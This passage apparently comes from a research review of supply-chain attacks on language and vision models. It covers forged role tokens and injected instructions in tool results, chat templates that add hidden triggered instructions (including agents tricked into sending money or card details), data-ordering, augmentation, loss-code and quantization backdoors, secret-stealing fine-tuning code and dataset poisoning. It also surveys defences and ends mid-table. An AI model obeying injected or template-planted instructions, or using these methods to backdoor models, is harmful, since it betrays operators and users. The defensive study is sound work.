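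On average, forged system messages succeeded more often after the fix. Without the reserved tokens, the same text stays inside the user's message, and some models were more likely to obey it there. The success rate rose from 25.7% to 90.9% for Llama-3.1-8B but fell from 100% to 71.3% for Qwen3.8-27B.

The fix worked best on forged tool results, but only two of the models had a template with a tool role, and nearly all of the improvement came from Qwen3.8-27B.

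Nameless tokenization was also more useful when combined with a sentence telling the model to treat the user's message as data. With that sentence alone, the bare instruction almost never worked on Llama-3.1-8B or Ministral-3-8B, but forged user messages still succeeded at least 98% of the time on both. Adding nameless tokenization cut this to 50.0% on Llama and 23.3% on Ministral. GPT-OSS-20B still obeyed nearly every injected instruction when the sentence was added, with or without nameless tokenization.

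Zhan and colleagues found a larger benefit from removing the reserved tokens. They placed forged messages in tool results and checked whether an agent called the attacker's tool. Encoding the markers as ordinary text reduced the success rate by 39 to 66 percentage points for three of four open models. For the fourth, Qwen3-8B, the reduction was only 8 points, because the model recognised the forged message from its wording as it reasoned. With reasoning turned off, the reduction was 50 points.

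The two studies conflict less than they appear to. In Yang and colleagues' main test, even misspelled markers worked 93% of the time, so real ones could do little better. Both studies also found a substantial benefit for tool results, at least on some models. The fix seems worth adopting, particularly for agents, but developers still need other protection against injected instructions.

Edelman, Edelman and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Mitigating Role Spoofing in LLMs*, suggest why attacks using text that only looks like a boundary succeed. In normal training conversations, a user's message has a typical style and layout as well as genuine control tokens. A model can identify the speaker from any of these, so training does little to make it rely on the control tokens alone. In a small artificial experiment, training a model to resist imitations of a user's style made it more susceptible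 to imitations of the layout.

Commercial models are vulnerable too. The researchers put fake user messages in tool results, and six models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google carried out the fake requests 63% to 104% as often as the same requests from the real user. The test favoured the attacker because it allowed any text in tool results, without filtering.

Edelman and colleagues also propose a detector based on linear probes. These are simple classifiers that estimate, from a model's internal activity, which speaker the model has assigned to a passage. The surrounding software has a record of the passage's actual source, so a mismatch between the two reveals a forgery. In their tests, the probes separated clean conversations from forged ones almost perfectly.

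### Classifiers that split text differently

Many services screen messages with a safety classifier, a separate model that checks for harmful requests or injected instructions. If the classifier and the main model have different tokenizers, they may split the same message into different pieces. The classifier can then misclassify a message that the main model still interprets correctly. This can happen even when the classifier performs well on ordinary text, so developers need to test the two models together, including on text altered to exploit the difference.

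## Experiments on chat templates

An attacker who edits the chat template can place extra text inside the operator's genuine system message. Because the template produces the real boundaries, this attack doesn't depend on the model mistaking a forged boundary for a real one, as it would if the attacker typed the boundary into a message.

### Why templates have so much influence

Most open models come with a template in Jinja, a small programming language with conditions, loops and ways of editing text. Templates need these features to support tool use and switching between modes of reasoning. The template runs on every request, usually after any filter that screens the user's messages, so the filter doesn't check what the template adds.

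Developers train chat models to prioritize the system message over the user's messages. The model receives only tokens, which don't indicate whether a sentence in the system message came from the operator or the template.

Let T be the original template, T′ an altered one, and h an instruction that the attacker wants to add. In the attack that researchers have studied most closely,

T′(x) = T(x) if the conversation x does not contain the trigger

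T′(x) = T(x + h) if it does

The trigger is the phrase that activates the backdoor, and x + h is the conversation with h added to the system message. If the trigger is present, the model receives the same tokens as if the operator had written h in the system message. Otherwise, it receives exactly the same text as before the template was changed, so testing on prompts without the trigger cannot reveal the backdoor.

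### A four-condition experiment

Fogel and colleagues tested this attack on eighteen open models from seven families, with 1 billion to 72 billion weights. The trigger was a short, everyday phrase, and the hidden instruction told the model to give plausible but wrong answers. They asked each model 500 factual questions under four conditions, using the original and the altered template, each with and without the trigger. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for Llama-3.1-8B under each condition.

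| Template | Without trigger | With trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 96.0 | 95.0 |
| Altered | 95.8 | 7.2 |

The trigger phrase alone lowered the model's score by 1.0 percentage point, and the altered template alone lowered it by 0.2 points. With the altered template, adding the trigger lowered the score by 88.6 points. Subtracting the trigger's own effect leaves 87.6 points due to the combination.

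Average accuracy across all eighteen models fell from 0.896 to 0.148 when both were present. It changed by an average of just 0.017 in the two conditions with only one of them. Llama-3.1-70B got one question in 500 right when both were present. The wrong answers were fluent and of the right type. For example, Llama-3.1-8B gave Sydney as the capital of Australia.

One model largely resisted. Qwen3-4B still answered 67.6% of the questions correctly, while no other model exceeded 30%.

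A second hidden instruction was for the models to include a link chosen by the attacker. None did so in any of the three control conditions. With the altered template and the trigger, they included a visible link 91% of the time on average, a link hidden in the answer's formatting 81% of the time and an encoded link 68% of the time. All eighteen figures for encoded links are exact multiples of 20%, which would be very unlikely if the prompts were independent, so these figures look less precise than the stated sample of 100 prompts per model implies.

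The researchers also repeated the tests on three models with four inference engines, the programs that load and run a model file. Accuracy under attack stayed between 2.0% and 9.8% in all twelve combinations. This is expected because any engine that runs the template as intended gives the model the same text.

The experiment shows that an attacker can use a downloaded file to deliver a system message with instructions to give wrong answers. This works on many kinds of model and doesn't affect ordinary use. These findings are more important than the wrong answers themselves, which are unsurprising given the instructions.

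### Attacks on agents

Wrong answers matter more when a model can act on them, so Fogel and colleagues tested three models on two agent benchmarks, AgentDojo and Agent Security Bench. AgentDojo simulates tasks in banking, office work, messaging and travel. An attack counted as successful if the agent carried out the attacker's goal, such as sending money to the wrong account. All figures in the table are percentages.

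| Model | AgentDojo: user's tasks completed with original template | AgentDojo: attack success | Agent Security Bench: altered template, no trigger | Agent Security Bench: attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-8B | 35.0 | 60.9 | 3.5 | 83.0 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 54.4 | 68.9 | 15.0 | 33.5 |
| Qwen3-8B | 58.2 | 19.2 | 7.0 | 15.8 |

The results depend heavily on the model and the task. GPT-OSS-20B was the most vulnerable of the three models on AgentDojo but far less vulnerable than Mistral-8B on the other benchmark. That benchmark's checker also counted the attacker's goal as achieved in 15.0% of episodes without the trigger, so the attack added only 18.5 percentage points. Within AgentDojo, the attack's success rate for Mistral-8B ranged from 22.3% on travel tasks to 78.6% on banking tasks.

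Even without the trigger, all three models' AgentDojo task completion rates were 3.3 to 7.4 points lower with the altered template. The researchers attribute this to variation between runs, which is plausible because the template adds no text when the trigger is absent.

The attack often failed on Qwen3-8B, which reasons at length before acting. In about 46% of the failures, its reasoning focused on the user's task and ignored the hidden instruction. In 28%, the model reached its token limit while still reasoning, and in 15% it got the attacker's account number wrong. It rarely refused. In every successful attack, the reasoning explicitly prioritized the hidden instruction.

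Fogel and colleagues conclude that the low rate is a side effect of how the model reasons and not a safety property. This is convincing for the token limit and the wrong account numbers, since nobody should rely on either for protection. It is less convincing for the largest group, because a model that keeps to the user's task is doing what a defender would want, although nothing suggests that it would do so consistently. The comparison between models is also imperfect, because the hidden instructions for the other two models specified the action more fully.

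The researchers tried three prompt injection defences from Agent Security Bench and found that they gave limited protection. The most effective, which adds a cautionary instruction to the prompt, reduced the attack's success rate on Mistral-8B from 83.0% to 36.2% but did not reduce it on Qwen3-8B. The other two barely changed the results for Mistral-8B. Such defences mostly try to separate trusted instructions from untrusted data, but a template places the attacker's text among the trusted instructions.

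Two case studies used more realistic software. In one, a shopping agent sent a full set of invented card details to a server that the researchers controlled. In the other, a coding assistant put a hostile script that captured login credentials into a web page. These studies show that the attack can work from start to finish, but they had too few trials to show how often it would. The shopping study had four trials with the trigger and three without, and the coding study had five of each. None of the three control trials on the shopping agent leaked anything, but by the statistical method used elsewhere in the paper, the true rate could still be as high as 56%. The control task also ended before the agent reached a payment page, so the trigger was not the only difference between the two tasks.

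### A second attack with a different design

In *BadTemplate*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) also used an altered template to add an instruction to the system message. Their models classified texts, for example as spam or legitimate, and the instruction was to give a particular label to any text containing the trigger. The trigger was either a meaningless word or a full sentence.

The important difference is in who checks for the trigger. In Fogel and colleagues' attack, the template checks and adds nothing if the trigger is absent. In BadTemplate, the instruction is present in every request and the model has to decide whether it applies:

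T′(x) = T(x + h) for every conversation x

This makes the attack easier to notice. Anyone who logs the text that reaches the model would see the instruction at once. The instruction can also disrupt ordinary answers. Accuracy usually changed little, but Mistral-Small's accuracy on clean spam messages fell from 77.25% to 51.75%.

Wang and colleagues tested six models, which they ran themselves, on five sets of texts. With a single word as the trigger, the altered template made Llama-3.1-70B give the attacker's label to at least 99.6% of the texts in three sets, 93.9% in a fourth and 35.6% in the fifth. Some texts belong in the attacker's category anyway, so these rates should be compared with a baseline. With two equally common categories, a model that ignored the instruction and classified everything correctly would still give the attacker's label to 50% of the texts. By that standard, the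 attack had no effect on Mistral-Small in the set with six kinds of product review, where the rate was 16.6%, compared with 16.7% expected by chance.

For three further models, including Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4o-mini, the success rate was between 91% and 100%. The researchers couldn't change these services' templates, so they put the instruction directly in the system message. This is a fair test of whether the models would obey the instruction, but it doesn't show that an outsider could attack the services this way, because the attacker would need access to the company's systems.

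Wang and colleagues also found that, on Llama-3.1-70B, the instruction worked better in the system message than in the user's message on all five sets. This supports the idea that a template's influence comes partly from where it can insert text.

### Does following instructions well increase the risk?

Both groups suggest that models that follow instructions more reliably are easier to misuse through a template. Fogel and colleagues note that several models with high scores on SORRY-Bench, which tests whether models refuse unsafe requests, inserted the attacker's link almost every time. They acknowledge that this correlation does not establish a cause. Wang and colleagues offer the same explanation for why attacks succeeded more often on the commercial models they tested.

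Some of the data fit. In the Llama family, the rate for visible links rose with model size, from 39% at 1 billion weights to 64%, 85% and then 100% at 70 billion. Larger models in the Qwen2.5 family also gave more wrong answers on demand.

Other results don't fit this pattern. Qwen3-4B inserted the visible link every time but rarely followed the instruction to answer wrongly. Llama-3.1-8B never produced the encoded link, although the smaller Llama-3.2-1B did so in 80% of tests. On AgentDojo, Qwen3-8B completed the most user tasks and was the least vulnerable to attack. In Wang and colleagues' tests on product reviews, the attack worked in 78.8% of cases on DeepSeek-7B, the weakest of the six classifiers, and less than half as often on Llama-3.1-70B.

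SORRY-Bench is also an awkward measure for this purpose because it gives higher scores for refusal, so a model could follow ordinary instructions perfectly and still score badly. A better test would compare versions of one model that differ only in how much instruction-following training they had.

The evidence supports the claim that a more capable model is often better at carrying out a simple hidden instruction, but it does not show that training a model to be safe makes it less secure. *From Discovery to Large-Scale Validation* (Fogel, 2026) makes the more useful argument that the risk depends on who controls the template, because a model that reliably follows its system message will follow an attacker's as well as the operator's. Making models less obedient would be a poor remedy, since operators rely on the same behaviour to limit what their products do.

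### When the format is merely wrong

A template can weaken a model's safety training without containing any hidden instruction. Jiang, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *ChatBug*, sent several models 520 harmful requests in an unfamiliar format. When the control tokens were missing, the share of harmful answers rose from 0% to 50% for Llama-3-8B and from 6.3% to 76.9% for GPT-3.5. Llama-2 was more resistant, at 12.7%.

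This is likely because developers use conversations in one format to train models to refuse, so the training carries over imperfectly to other formats. Using the wrong control tokens weakened some models' refusals less than using none. With another model's template, Llama-3-8B gave harmful answers to no more than 1.5% of requests.

These models are now old, and the figures may not apply to current ones. Jiang and colleagues couldn't run this test on Claude or Gemini because their interfaces didn't let users change the format. But the result means that a volunteer who packages a model with a faulty template could weaken its refusals by accident. Training a model on such attacks reduced the problem but made its general performance considerably worse.

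### Reading and comparing templates

A malicious template is readable text, unlike a backdoor in the weights. Fogel and colleagues' attack added fewer than ten lines. Some templates run to hundreds of lines, so a hurried reader could miss the addition, but a line-by-line comparison with the original would show it immediately. The researchers have released a tool that shows any differences between the templates in two GGUF files.

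Inspecting a template without comparing it to the original is less reliable, at least when an AI model does it. Wang and colleagues asked GPT-4o whether each of 40 altered templates contained malicious instructions, repeating the question five times. It never flagged 35 of them, probably because an instruction to label certain texts in a certain way looks like a normal part of a classification task. It raised no false alarms on the unaltered templates.

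Comparison also works on a large scale because most files share a small number of templates. In *Trust at Inference Time*, Hodgkinson reduced about 156,000 GGUF files to roughly 50 templates worth inspecting and found nothing malicious. However, a later scan, *Canary*, reports 24 malicious templates among 185,000 models.

A template that differs from the original may be harmless, since volunteers often change templates for legitimate reasons, such as making a model work with different software. A person still has to judge what the change does. The defender also needs a genuine original to compare against. Some engines avoid the problem for common models by using their own built-in templates, but models that call tools or process images often need the template in the file.

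### Hardened templates

Defenders can also make use of a template's position. Fogel and colleagues wrote a hardened template that removes imitation control tokens from users' messages and labels the remaining text as untrusted. They tested it on seven models, with 100 jailbreak attempts on each. Jailbreaks are prompts designed to make a model ignore its safety training. The table gives the average percentage of attempts that the models refused.

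| Setting | Refused |
|---|---|
| Original template | 61.1 |
| Safety instructions in the system message | 67.1 |
| Hardened template | 69.4 |
| Both | 73.4 |

The models refused almost none of the harmless questions in any setting. The improvement was uneven. The hardened template alone made no difference to Mistral-8B, which still refused only 29% of the attempts. Llama-3.1-70B refused fewer attempts with both measures than with either one alone, though a difference of that size could be chance with only 100 prompts.

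Fogel argues that templates can enforce limits that a system message can't, because they run before any text can influence the model. This is true of removing imitation control tokens, which happens regardless of what the model does, but not of the label, which is just more text and may not affect the model's output. A hardened template also gives no protection against an attacker who replaces the template.

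### Code or configuration?

Fogel first described the attack in July 2025, after reporting it to two companies, and recounts their replies in *LLM Backdoors at the Inference Level* (2025). Hugging Face received the report on 6 June and asked for more information. A week later it decided that the problem was a matter of how its website displays templates, not a vulnerability. It planned no immediate changes but said it would consider the issue in future designs. LM Studio, which makes an application for running models on a personal computer, replied on 20 June that users are responsible for reviewing the models they download and choosing ones they trust.

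The disagreement is partly about whether a template counts as code. Hugging Face's scanners check for files that could take over a computer. By that standard, a template is harmless in a properly restricted engine but can be dangerous in an unrestricted one, as the 2024 flaw in llama-cpp-python showed. Fogel and colleagues uploaded two altered files, and both passed every automatic check. They argue that a template is security-relevant code because its logic determines what the model receives.

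Fogel has a commercial interest in this view, since Fogel's employer, Pillar Security, sells a product that detects malicious templates. But the experiments support treating templates with the same scrutiny as programs, because they show that a template can make a model answer 85% of factual questions wrongly, and only when a particular phrase appears.

Users could not easily do the review that LM Studio expects of them, which makes its position less reasonable. According to Fogel, LM Studio's model browser did not display templates, and the application loaded them automatically. Hugging Face's website displayed one template for a whole repository, even though each GGUF file contains its own. A careful user could therefore read a harmless template on the website and download a file with a different one.

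## Experiments on data loading and training code

Tampering with the training software changes the model's weights, unlike tampering with a chat template. An attacker may not have to alter the training data, because the final weights depend partly on the order of the examples.

### Why order matters

The slope of the loss depends on a weight's current value, and every training step changes that value, so each example alters the effect of the next.

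A model with one weight, θ, and two training examples is enough to show this. The losses on the two examples are

L₁ = ½(θ − 1)², with slope θ − 1

L₂ = (3/2)(θ + 1)², with slope 3(θ + 1)

The weight starts at 0 and the learning rate is 0.1. If training uses the first example and then the second, the first example's slope is −1 and the weight moves to 0.1. The second example's slope there is 3 × 1.1 = 3.3, so the weight ends at 0.1 − 0.33 = −0.23. In the opposite order, the second example's slope is 3 and the weight moves to −0.3. The first example's slope is then −1.3, so the weight ends at −0.3 + 0.13 = −0.17. Changing only the order of the two examples changes the final weight by 0.06.

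Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2021), in *Manipulating SGD with Data Ordering Attacks*, built their attacks on this gap. They write the result of a series of steps, with learning rate η, as

final weight = starting weight − η × (sum of slopes at the start) + η² × (order-dependent term) + smaller terms

The order-dependent term is the sum, over each pair of batches, of the slope of the earlier batch times the curvature of the later one (the rate at which its slope changes). In the example, the slopes at the start are −1 and 3 and the curvatures are 1 and 3. The first two parts of the formula give 0 − 0.1 × (−1 + 3) = −0.2 in either order. If the first example comes first, the order-dependent term is 3 × (−1) = −3, which contributes −0.03. If the second comes first, the term is 1 × 3 = 3, which contributes +0.03. These two contributions account for the whole gap.

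Developers normally shuffle the data, which cancels out most of these small effects. LeDoux (2026) explains in *The Order Is The Message* that their total grows with the square root of the number of steps when the order is random, but in direct proportion to the number of steps when the order keeps pushing the weights the same way. Over 10,000 steps, the total is 100 times the effect of one step in the first case and 10,000 times in the second.

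### Attacks that leave every example intact

The basic attacker in Shumailov and colleagues' work controls how the training software groups and orders the data, but can't see the model, edit an example or study the dataset in advance. During the first epoch (one full pass through the data), the attacker's code passes everything on unchanged and trains a small model of its own on the same batches. After that, the code sorts the data by how badly the small model predicts it. The code could run in the data loader, the operating system or the storage system.

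The researchers trained two image classifiers, one on CIFAR-10 (ten classes) and one on CIFAR-100 (a hundred classes), and a simple text classifier on AGNews, a collection of news articles sorted by topic. One attack changed only the order of the batches. The other also moved examples between batches, so that one batch might contain only difficult examples and another only easy ones. The table gives test accuracy in per cent, with ranges covering four ways of sorting.

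| Dataset | Normal training | Whole batches reordered | Examples rearranged |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 90.5 | 78.2–79.7 | 26.1–31.0 |
| CIFAR-100 | 75.6 | 51.5–54.0 | 18.0–31.4 |
| AGNews | 90.9 | 90.4–91.8 | 56.5–89.2 |

The last column understates the damage to the image classifiers. The researchers reported each model's best epoch, which for this attack was the first, when the attacker's code was still only monitoring. In almost all later epochs, the image classifiers did little better than random guessing.

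Reordering whole batches does less harm because each batch averages many examples, and averages differ from one another less than single examples do. The researchers' theory also predicts this. For a model with one weight, small steps and normally distributed slopes, they proved that sorting increases the expected order-dependent term whenever

σ / μ ≥ √π × (M / m − 1)

Here μ and σ are the mean and spread of the slopes, and m and M are the smallest and largest curvature. Averaging reduces σ but not μ, which makes the condition harder to meet. The proof covers only the size of the term; experiments show that accuracy falls as a result.

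On AGNews, reordering whole batches barely changed accuracy. Rearranging individual examples lowered it substantially with three of the four sorting methods, but these results come from single runs, and the researchers report a standard deviation of up to 15 percentage points for text.

Drawing new batches every epoch is a simple precaution that defeats the weaker attack, which reorders batches. With this precaution, accuracy on CIFAR-10 stayed between 89.4% and 90.3% under that attack, almost the normal level. The stronger attack still reduced accuracy to between 11% and 35%.

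Developers might miss the effects of reordering batches, though they would quickly notice a classifier that guesses. The CIFAR-10 models trained on reordered batches classified more than 99% of their training images correctly, so only a test on new images would have revealed the problem. In another experiment, reordering batches in only the tenth epoch still left accuracy 3% lower at the hundredth.

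### A backdoor from genuine images

Shumailov and colleagues also planted a backdoor using only genuine, correctly labelled images. This works because a training step depends on the average slope of a batch, which can be nearly the same for different batches. In a model with one weight, two genuine examples with slopes of 1 and 3 have the same effect as a forged example with a slope of 2. The attacker calculates the update that a batch of altered images would cause, then looks for genuine images that cause nearly the same update.

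A match doesn't always exist. If every genuine example moves one weight exactly twice as far as another, no selection of examples can move both weights equally.

The researchers tested two triggers, each changing 30% of the image, on the VGG16 classifier. An attacker with access to the model could make it give the chosen label to 91% of images carrying the more effective trigger (standard deviation 13 points across target labels). Without access, the figure was 68% (standard deviation 19 points). Ordinary poisoning, in which the attacker alters the training images themselves, achieved more than 99%.

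These are the best results from three batch sizes. Without access to the model, the other two sizes gave 49% and 56%. The second trigger worked far less well, succeeding 22% to 34% of the time with access and 16% to 18% without, where chance is about 10%. Its results suggest that the paper overstates the method when it says an attacker could use it to introduce arbitrary behaviour into a model.

The backdoor also requires the attacker's code to repeat some images and leave others out, not just reorder them. A developer who counted how often each image reached the model could notice this.

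### Larger models and newer tests

All of this early work used small models, and apparently no one has published a test of an order-only attack on a large language model. The newest order-only experiment, in *Let the Neurons Die* (Li, Qiu and colleagues, 2026), used an even smaller model, a simple network trained to recognise handwritten digits. The attacker had full access to the model and chose which 100 of the 60,000 training examples came first. After five epochs, accuracy was 95.04% instead of 95.93%.

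This result comes from one run per condition, and choosing the first 20 examples reduced accuracy more than choosing the first 50, so some of the difference may be chance. Adding 200 artificial examples did much more harm, usually reducing accuracy to between 86% and 88%, even though the developer's software shuffled the data.

LeDoux found a far larger effect on an artificial task, arithmetic with remainders. Models received the same examples the same number of times in different orders. With either of two orders repeated every epoch, the model reached 99.5% accuracy on new problems within 659 epochs. With a new shuffle each epoch, it reached only 0.30% after 5,000 epochs, and an order designed to be harmful prevented learning entirely. The successful models' internal solution also reflected the order's structure, even though no single example contained that structure.

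LeDoux argues that an audit of the training data can't detect this influence, because every example is legitimate and the dataset as a whole is unchanged. The argument is sound for audits that look only at content. It is much less certain that the effect would be as large on other tasks, since the experiment used one mathematical task with an unusually regular structure.

The best evidence on large language models comes from experiments that altered the training data. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained models with 600 million to 13 billion weights on text that included documents that taught them to produce gibberish after a trigger. At every size, 250 of these documents were enough, although the largest models trained on more than 20 times as much clean data as the smallest. For the 13-billion-weight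 model, those documents made up 0.00016% of the training text.

The researchers also varied how many altered examples each batch contained when training a model with 6.9 billion weights. When batches contained many, the backdoor needed more altered examples in total, possibly because the model needs a certain number of successive training steps on such data. The grouping also affected how quickly the backdoor faded during later training on clean data. A data loader could therefore influence how well poisoning works in a large model, but these tests don't show that data order alone could plant a backdoor in one.

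### Malicious augmentation code

A backdoor is easier to plant in augmentation code, because that code is meant to change the examples. In *Augmentation Backdoors* (2022), Rance, Zhao and colleagues gave the attacker control of only this code and left the stored dataset clean. Developers often take augmentation code from an outside library without reading it.

In the simplest version, the code applied an ordinary transformation, such as a rotation or a blur, to some of the images and changed their labels to a class the attacker chose, so that the transformation became the trigger. On CIFAR-10, six such backdoors worked on 98.7% to 100% of the transformed test images. The backdoored models' accuracy on untransformed images was between 92.5% and 94.7%, compared with 94.4% for a clean model. A few other results were weaker, such as 81% and 84% for two image-mixing triggers on handwritten digits.

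A developer could detect this version by reading the code or by checking the labels after augmentation. The researchers also built two versions that leave every label unchanged. One uses an image-generating network trained to add the trigger to some of its pictures. The backdoor is in that network's weights, so reading the code would not reveal it, but looking at the pictures might.

The other version chooses the settings of a legitimate augmentation method so that the resulting images push the model towards the backdoor. Shumailov and colleagues chose genuine images on the same principle. But augmentation settings can vary continuously, so a close match is easier to find, and Rance and colleagues report that their version worked significantly better.

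### Malicious loss code

The loss function is another small piece of code that strongly influences training. In *Blind Backdoors in Deep Learning Models*, Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov (2020) studied an attacker who can change only the code that computes the loss and never sees the training data, the training run or the finished model.

The malicious code makes altered copies of the inputs as training proceeds and calculates a second loss, which is low when the model shows the backdoor behaviour. It then returns a combination of the two:

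returned loss = α₀ × ordinary loss + α₁ × backdoor loss

The attacker can't adjust α₀ and α₁ by trial and error, so the code calculates them during training to balance the two goals. The rest of the training software works normally and trains the model to do both tasks. The table gives percentage accuracy for three of the experiments.

| Ordinary task | Ordinary task, clean code | Ordinary task, altered code | Backdoor task, clean code | Backdoor task, altered code |
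|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recognising objects | 65.3 | 65.3 | 0 | 99 |
| Counting faces | 87.3 | 86.9 | 4 | 62 |
| Judging film reviews | 91.4 | 91.3 | 53 | 98 |

In the first experiment, a small pattern made the model give the same wrong label to almost any picture. In the second, changing a single pixel switched a model from counting faces to identifying four particular people. In the third, the model labeled any review that mentioned a certain name as positive. The attacker doesn't need to change the input here, because ordinary reviewers may mention the name.

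The face-counting result is the most worrying despite its lower success rate. A building manager might install such a model because it supposedly doesn't identify anyone, and testing how well it counts would not reveal that it also identifies people.

Many defences against backdoors examine the training data or look for oddities in the finished model. In this attack the training data is clean, and Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov showed that malicious loss code could also train a model to pass the checks they examined. Reading the code is still effective, but the automated tests in three of the most popular PyTorch projects they looked at checked only the shape of the loss (how its numbers were arranged) and not its value. The attack also slows training and uses more memory, but a developer would notice only if they knew how much time and memory the same run normally needs.

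### Model code that runs during private fine-tuning

Many companies fine-tune open models on their own computers to keep their data private. In *Secret Stealing Attacks on Local LLM Fine-Tuning through Supply-Chain Model Code Backdoors*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested whether this protects the data when the model's publisher is malicious. The publisher controls the Python code that comes with the model, but not the customer's data or training scripts, and the training computer has no internet connection.

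During fine-tuning, the malicious code searches the training text for secrets such as passwords and account keys and makes the model memorise them. When the customer later offers the model as an online service, the publisher retrieves the secrets by sending it questions. Disconnecting the training computer from the network doesn't prevent this, because the secrets leave the company in the model's answers.

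The researchers planted artificial secrets in three datasets, where the secrets made up about 0.37% of the tokens. With a Llama model of 3 billion weights, the attacker recovered 98.4% to 100% of the secrets exactly, and the model's performance on its intended task fell by at most 3%. Recovery rates were similar for three larger models, with 7 to 8 billion weights. An earlier attack that altered only the model's weights recovered none of the secrets.

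The attack became less effective as the number of secrets grew. When secrets made up 0.68% of the tokens, recovery fell to 67% for the 3-billion-weight model and 85% for an 8-billion-weight model. The attacker also has to specify which kinds of secret the code searches for, so it will not find every kind of private information.

In these tests, four code scanners raised no alerts, and two AI models failed to identify the attack in 30 audits. The training loss would also have looked normal to the customer. The researchers suggest that carefully tracing the data through the code by hand, or looking for unusual patterns in the updates to each layer, could expose the attack.

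Differentially private training, which limits the influence of any one example and adds noise, reduced recovery to zero. It also removed more than half of the model's gain from fine-tuning, and malicious model code could turn it off. Refusing to run code supplied with a model and removing passwords and keys from the data before training are simpler precautions that avoid these problems.

The first precaution may be harder to follow than it sounds. Siddiq and colleagues found that custom code was rare on Hugging Face as a whole, but Li, Zhou and colleagues surveyed 60 top text-generation models and found that nearly half required users to run it.

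### Datasets that are only lists of addresses

Attackers who have no access to the developer's computers can also change what a data loader fetches. Some image collections are too large or legally difficult to distribute as files, so their publishers release a list of web addresses and captions, and each developer downloads the pictures. Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, point out that the picture at an address may have changed since the publisher compiled the list.

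The attacker they studied buys expired domain names, and so controls the images at those addresses but not the captions. For $60, such an attacker could have controlled 0.01% of LAION-400M, or about 40,000 images. The researchers bought some of these domains and, without serving any altered images, recorded more than 800 dataset downloads that an attacker could have poisoned.

To measure the effect safely, the researchers replaced 1,000 images in their own copy of LAION-400M and trained a model on it. The attack made the model misclassify a chosen picture in 60% of trials. In a second test, it made a filter treat a chosen picture as indecent in more than 90% of trials.

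The researchers searched two datasets for signs that someone had already carried out this attack and found none. The closest case was an expired domain name whose new owner served advertisements in place of the images.

The publisher can fix this by including a cryptographic hash of every image, a short value that changes if any part of the file changes. The downloading software then rejects any image whose hash doesn't match. After the researchers contacted the publishers, six datasets added hashes, and the most popular download tool added an option to check them. Three large datasets released later had no hashes.

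Hash checks also reject images with harmless changes, such as those a website has resized. Of the 3.3 million images in one dataset from 2018, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million matched their original hashes. Requiring a match would therefore discard more than half of the available images, which gives developers a reason to leave the check off.

Hashes cannot help if the data was already malicious when the publisher collected it. Carlini and colleagues estimated that an attacker could insert edits into up to 6.5% of English Wikipedia's articles just before the site copied them for its regular public archive. Even if volunteers soon removed the edits from the website, the archive would still contain them. Limits on how fast one person can edit would probably keep the real figure well below 6.5%. Wikipedia could reduce the risk by copying articles in a random order,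 or by delaying each archive until moderators have had time to correct it.

Developers of AI agents face a similar problem when they collect training data automatically. In *Malice in Agentland*, Boisvert, Puri and colleagues (2025) studied agents that learn from recordings of a more capable agent. An attacker who controls a web page or tool that the more capable agent uses can hide instructions there, and that agent's response becomes part of the training data. In one test, about 200 of 4,000 recordings were corrupted this way. The study also tested attacks that supplied bad recordings directly. Across its attacks, a small number of bad recordings was enough to make the trained agents leak confidential information more than 80% of the time when the trigger appeared. The agents used language models with 3 to 8 billion weights, so this kind of attack, unlike those that only change the order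 of the training data, works on fairly recent language models.

### What training records can reveal

Data loaders usually derive the order of training examples from a seed, a starting number from which software calculates a sequence that looks random. The same seed and software produce the same order. A developer who records the seed and the order in which examples reached the model can therefore recalculate the intended order and compare it with the recorded one. This would expose the sorting attacks, as long as the attacker can't alter the records.

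A dishonest trainer might instead search for a convenient order and record it accurately. *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (2023) proposes calculating the seed partly from the dataset, so that changing one bit of the data produces an unrelated order. Reusing one fixed order for every epoch would also be easy to check, but LeDoux's results suggest it could change what the model learns.

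Replay is a broader check, in which someone else repeats part of the training and compares the resulting weights. *SciCheck* (2026) does this for randomly chosen segments, and *Training Witnesses* (2026) for any recorded update that someone challenges. According to *SciCheck*, a segment with altered gradients or substituted data would not reproduce. The comparison has to allow for small differences because rounding varies across hardware.

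A replay follows the recorded procedure, so it can't show that the procedure was sound. *OVIG* (2026), for example, takes the seeds and batch order as given, so if the recorded order is malicious, an honest replay will reproduce the same weights. Repeating the training with the same compromised augmentation library or loss function will also give a matching result, so the check needs a copy of the code that the attacker could not have changed.

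## Models that change between testing and use

Even a developer who has checked the training software and the finished weights may not run exactly what they tested. To save memory, people often quantize a model, which means storing each weight with fewer digits. A compiler may then translate the model into machine code for a particular chip. A commercial service also uses serving software, which passes each request to the model and returns the answer.

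The safety question is whether the model that people tested is the one that runs. Chen, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Your Compiler is Backdooring Your Model*, distinguish three standards for answering it. With M for the tested model and R for the running one, they are

identical scores: M(x) = R(x) for every input x

identical decisions: M and R give the same top answer for every input x

identical observed decisions: M and R give the same top answer for every input x that someone has tried

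Chen and colleagues wrote these definitions for compiled classifiers, but they also suit quantization and serving software. Ordinary testing can establish only the third.

### Quantization

Suppose a file format can store only multiples of 0.5, so quantization rounds every weight between 0.25 and 0.75 to 0.5. A model with one weight misbehaves whenever the weight times the input exceeds 4. With a weight of 0.3 and an input of 10, the product is 3 and nothing happens. After quantization the weight is 0.5 and the product is 5, so the model misbehaves. Many different sets of weights round to the same values, so a harmless model and a harmful one can have the same quantized version.

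*Mind the Gap* (Egashira, Staab and colleagues, 2025) describes an attack on GGUF files that works this way. The attacker prepares the weights, unlike one who edits a chat template, and publishes them at full precision. An honest volunteer then converts them with unmodified software. Anyone who tested only the original would miss the attack, because it appears only after conversion.

The researchers trained a harmful behaviour into each model, then trained it out of the full-precision version while limiting how far the weights could move, so that most would still round to the same values. Popular GGUF formats choose their rounding steps to suit each block of weights, which makes it impractical to calculate exactly which weight changes will alter the rounded values, but estimates were accurate enough for the attack to work.

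The experiments covered three models with 1.5 billion to 8 billion weights. The table gives percentages for Llama-3.1-8B and a widely used 4-bit format. Each row is a separate attack.

| Behaviour | Clean model, full precision | Altered model, full precision | Altered model, 4-bit |
|---|---|---|---|
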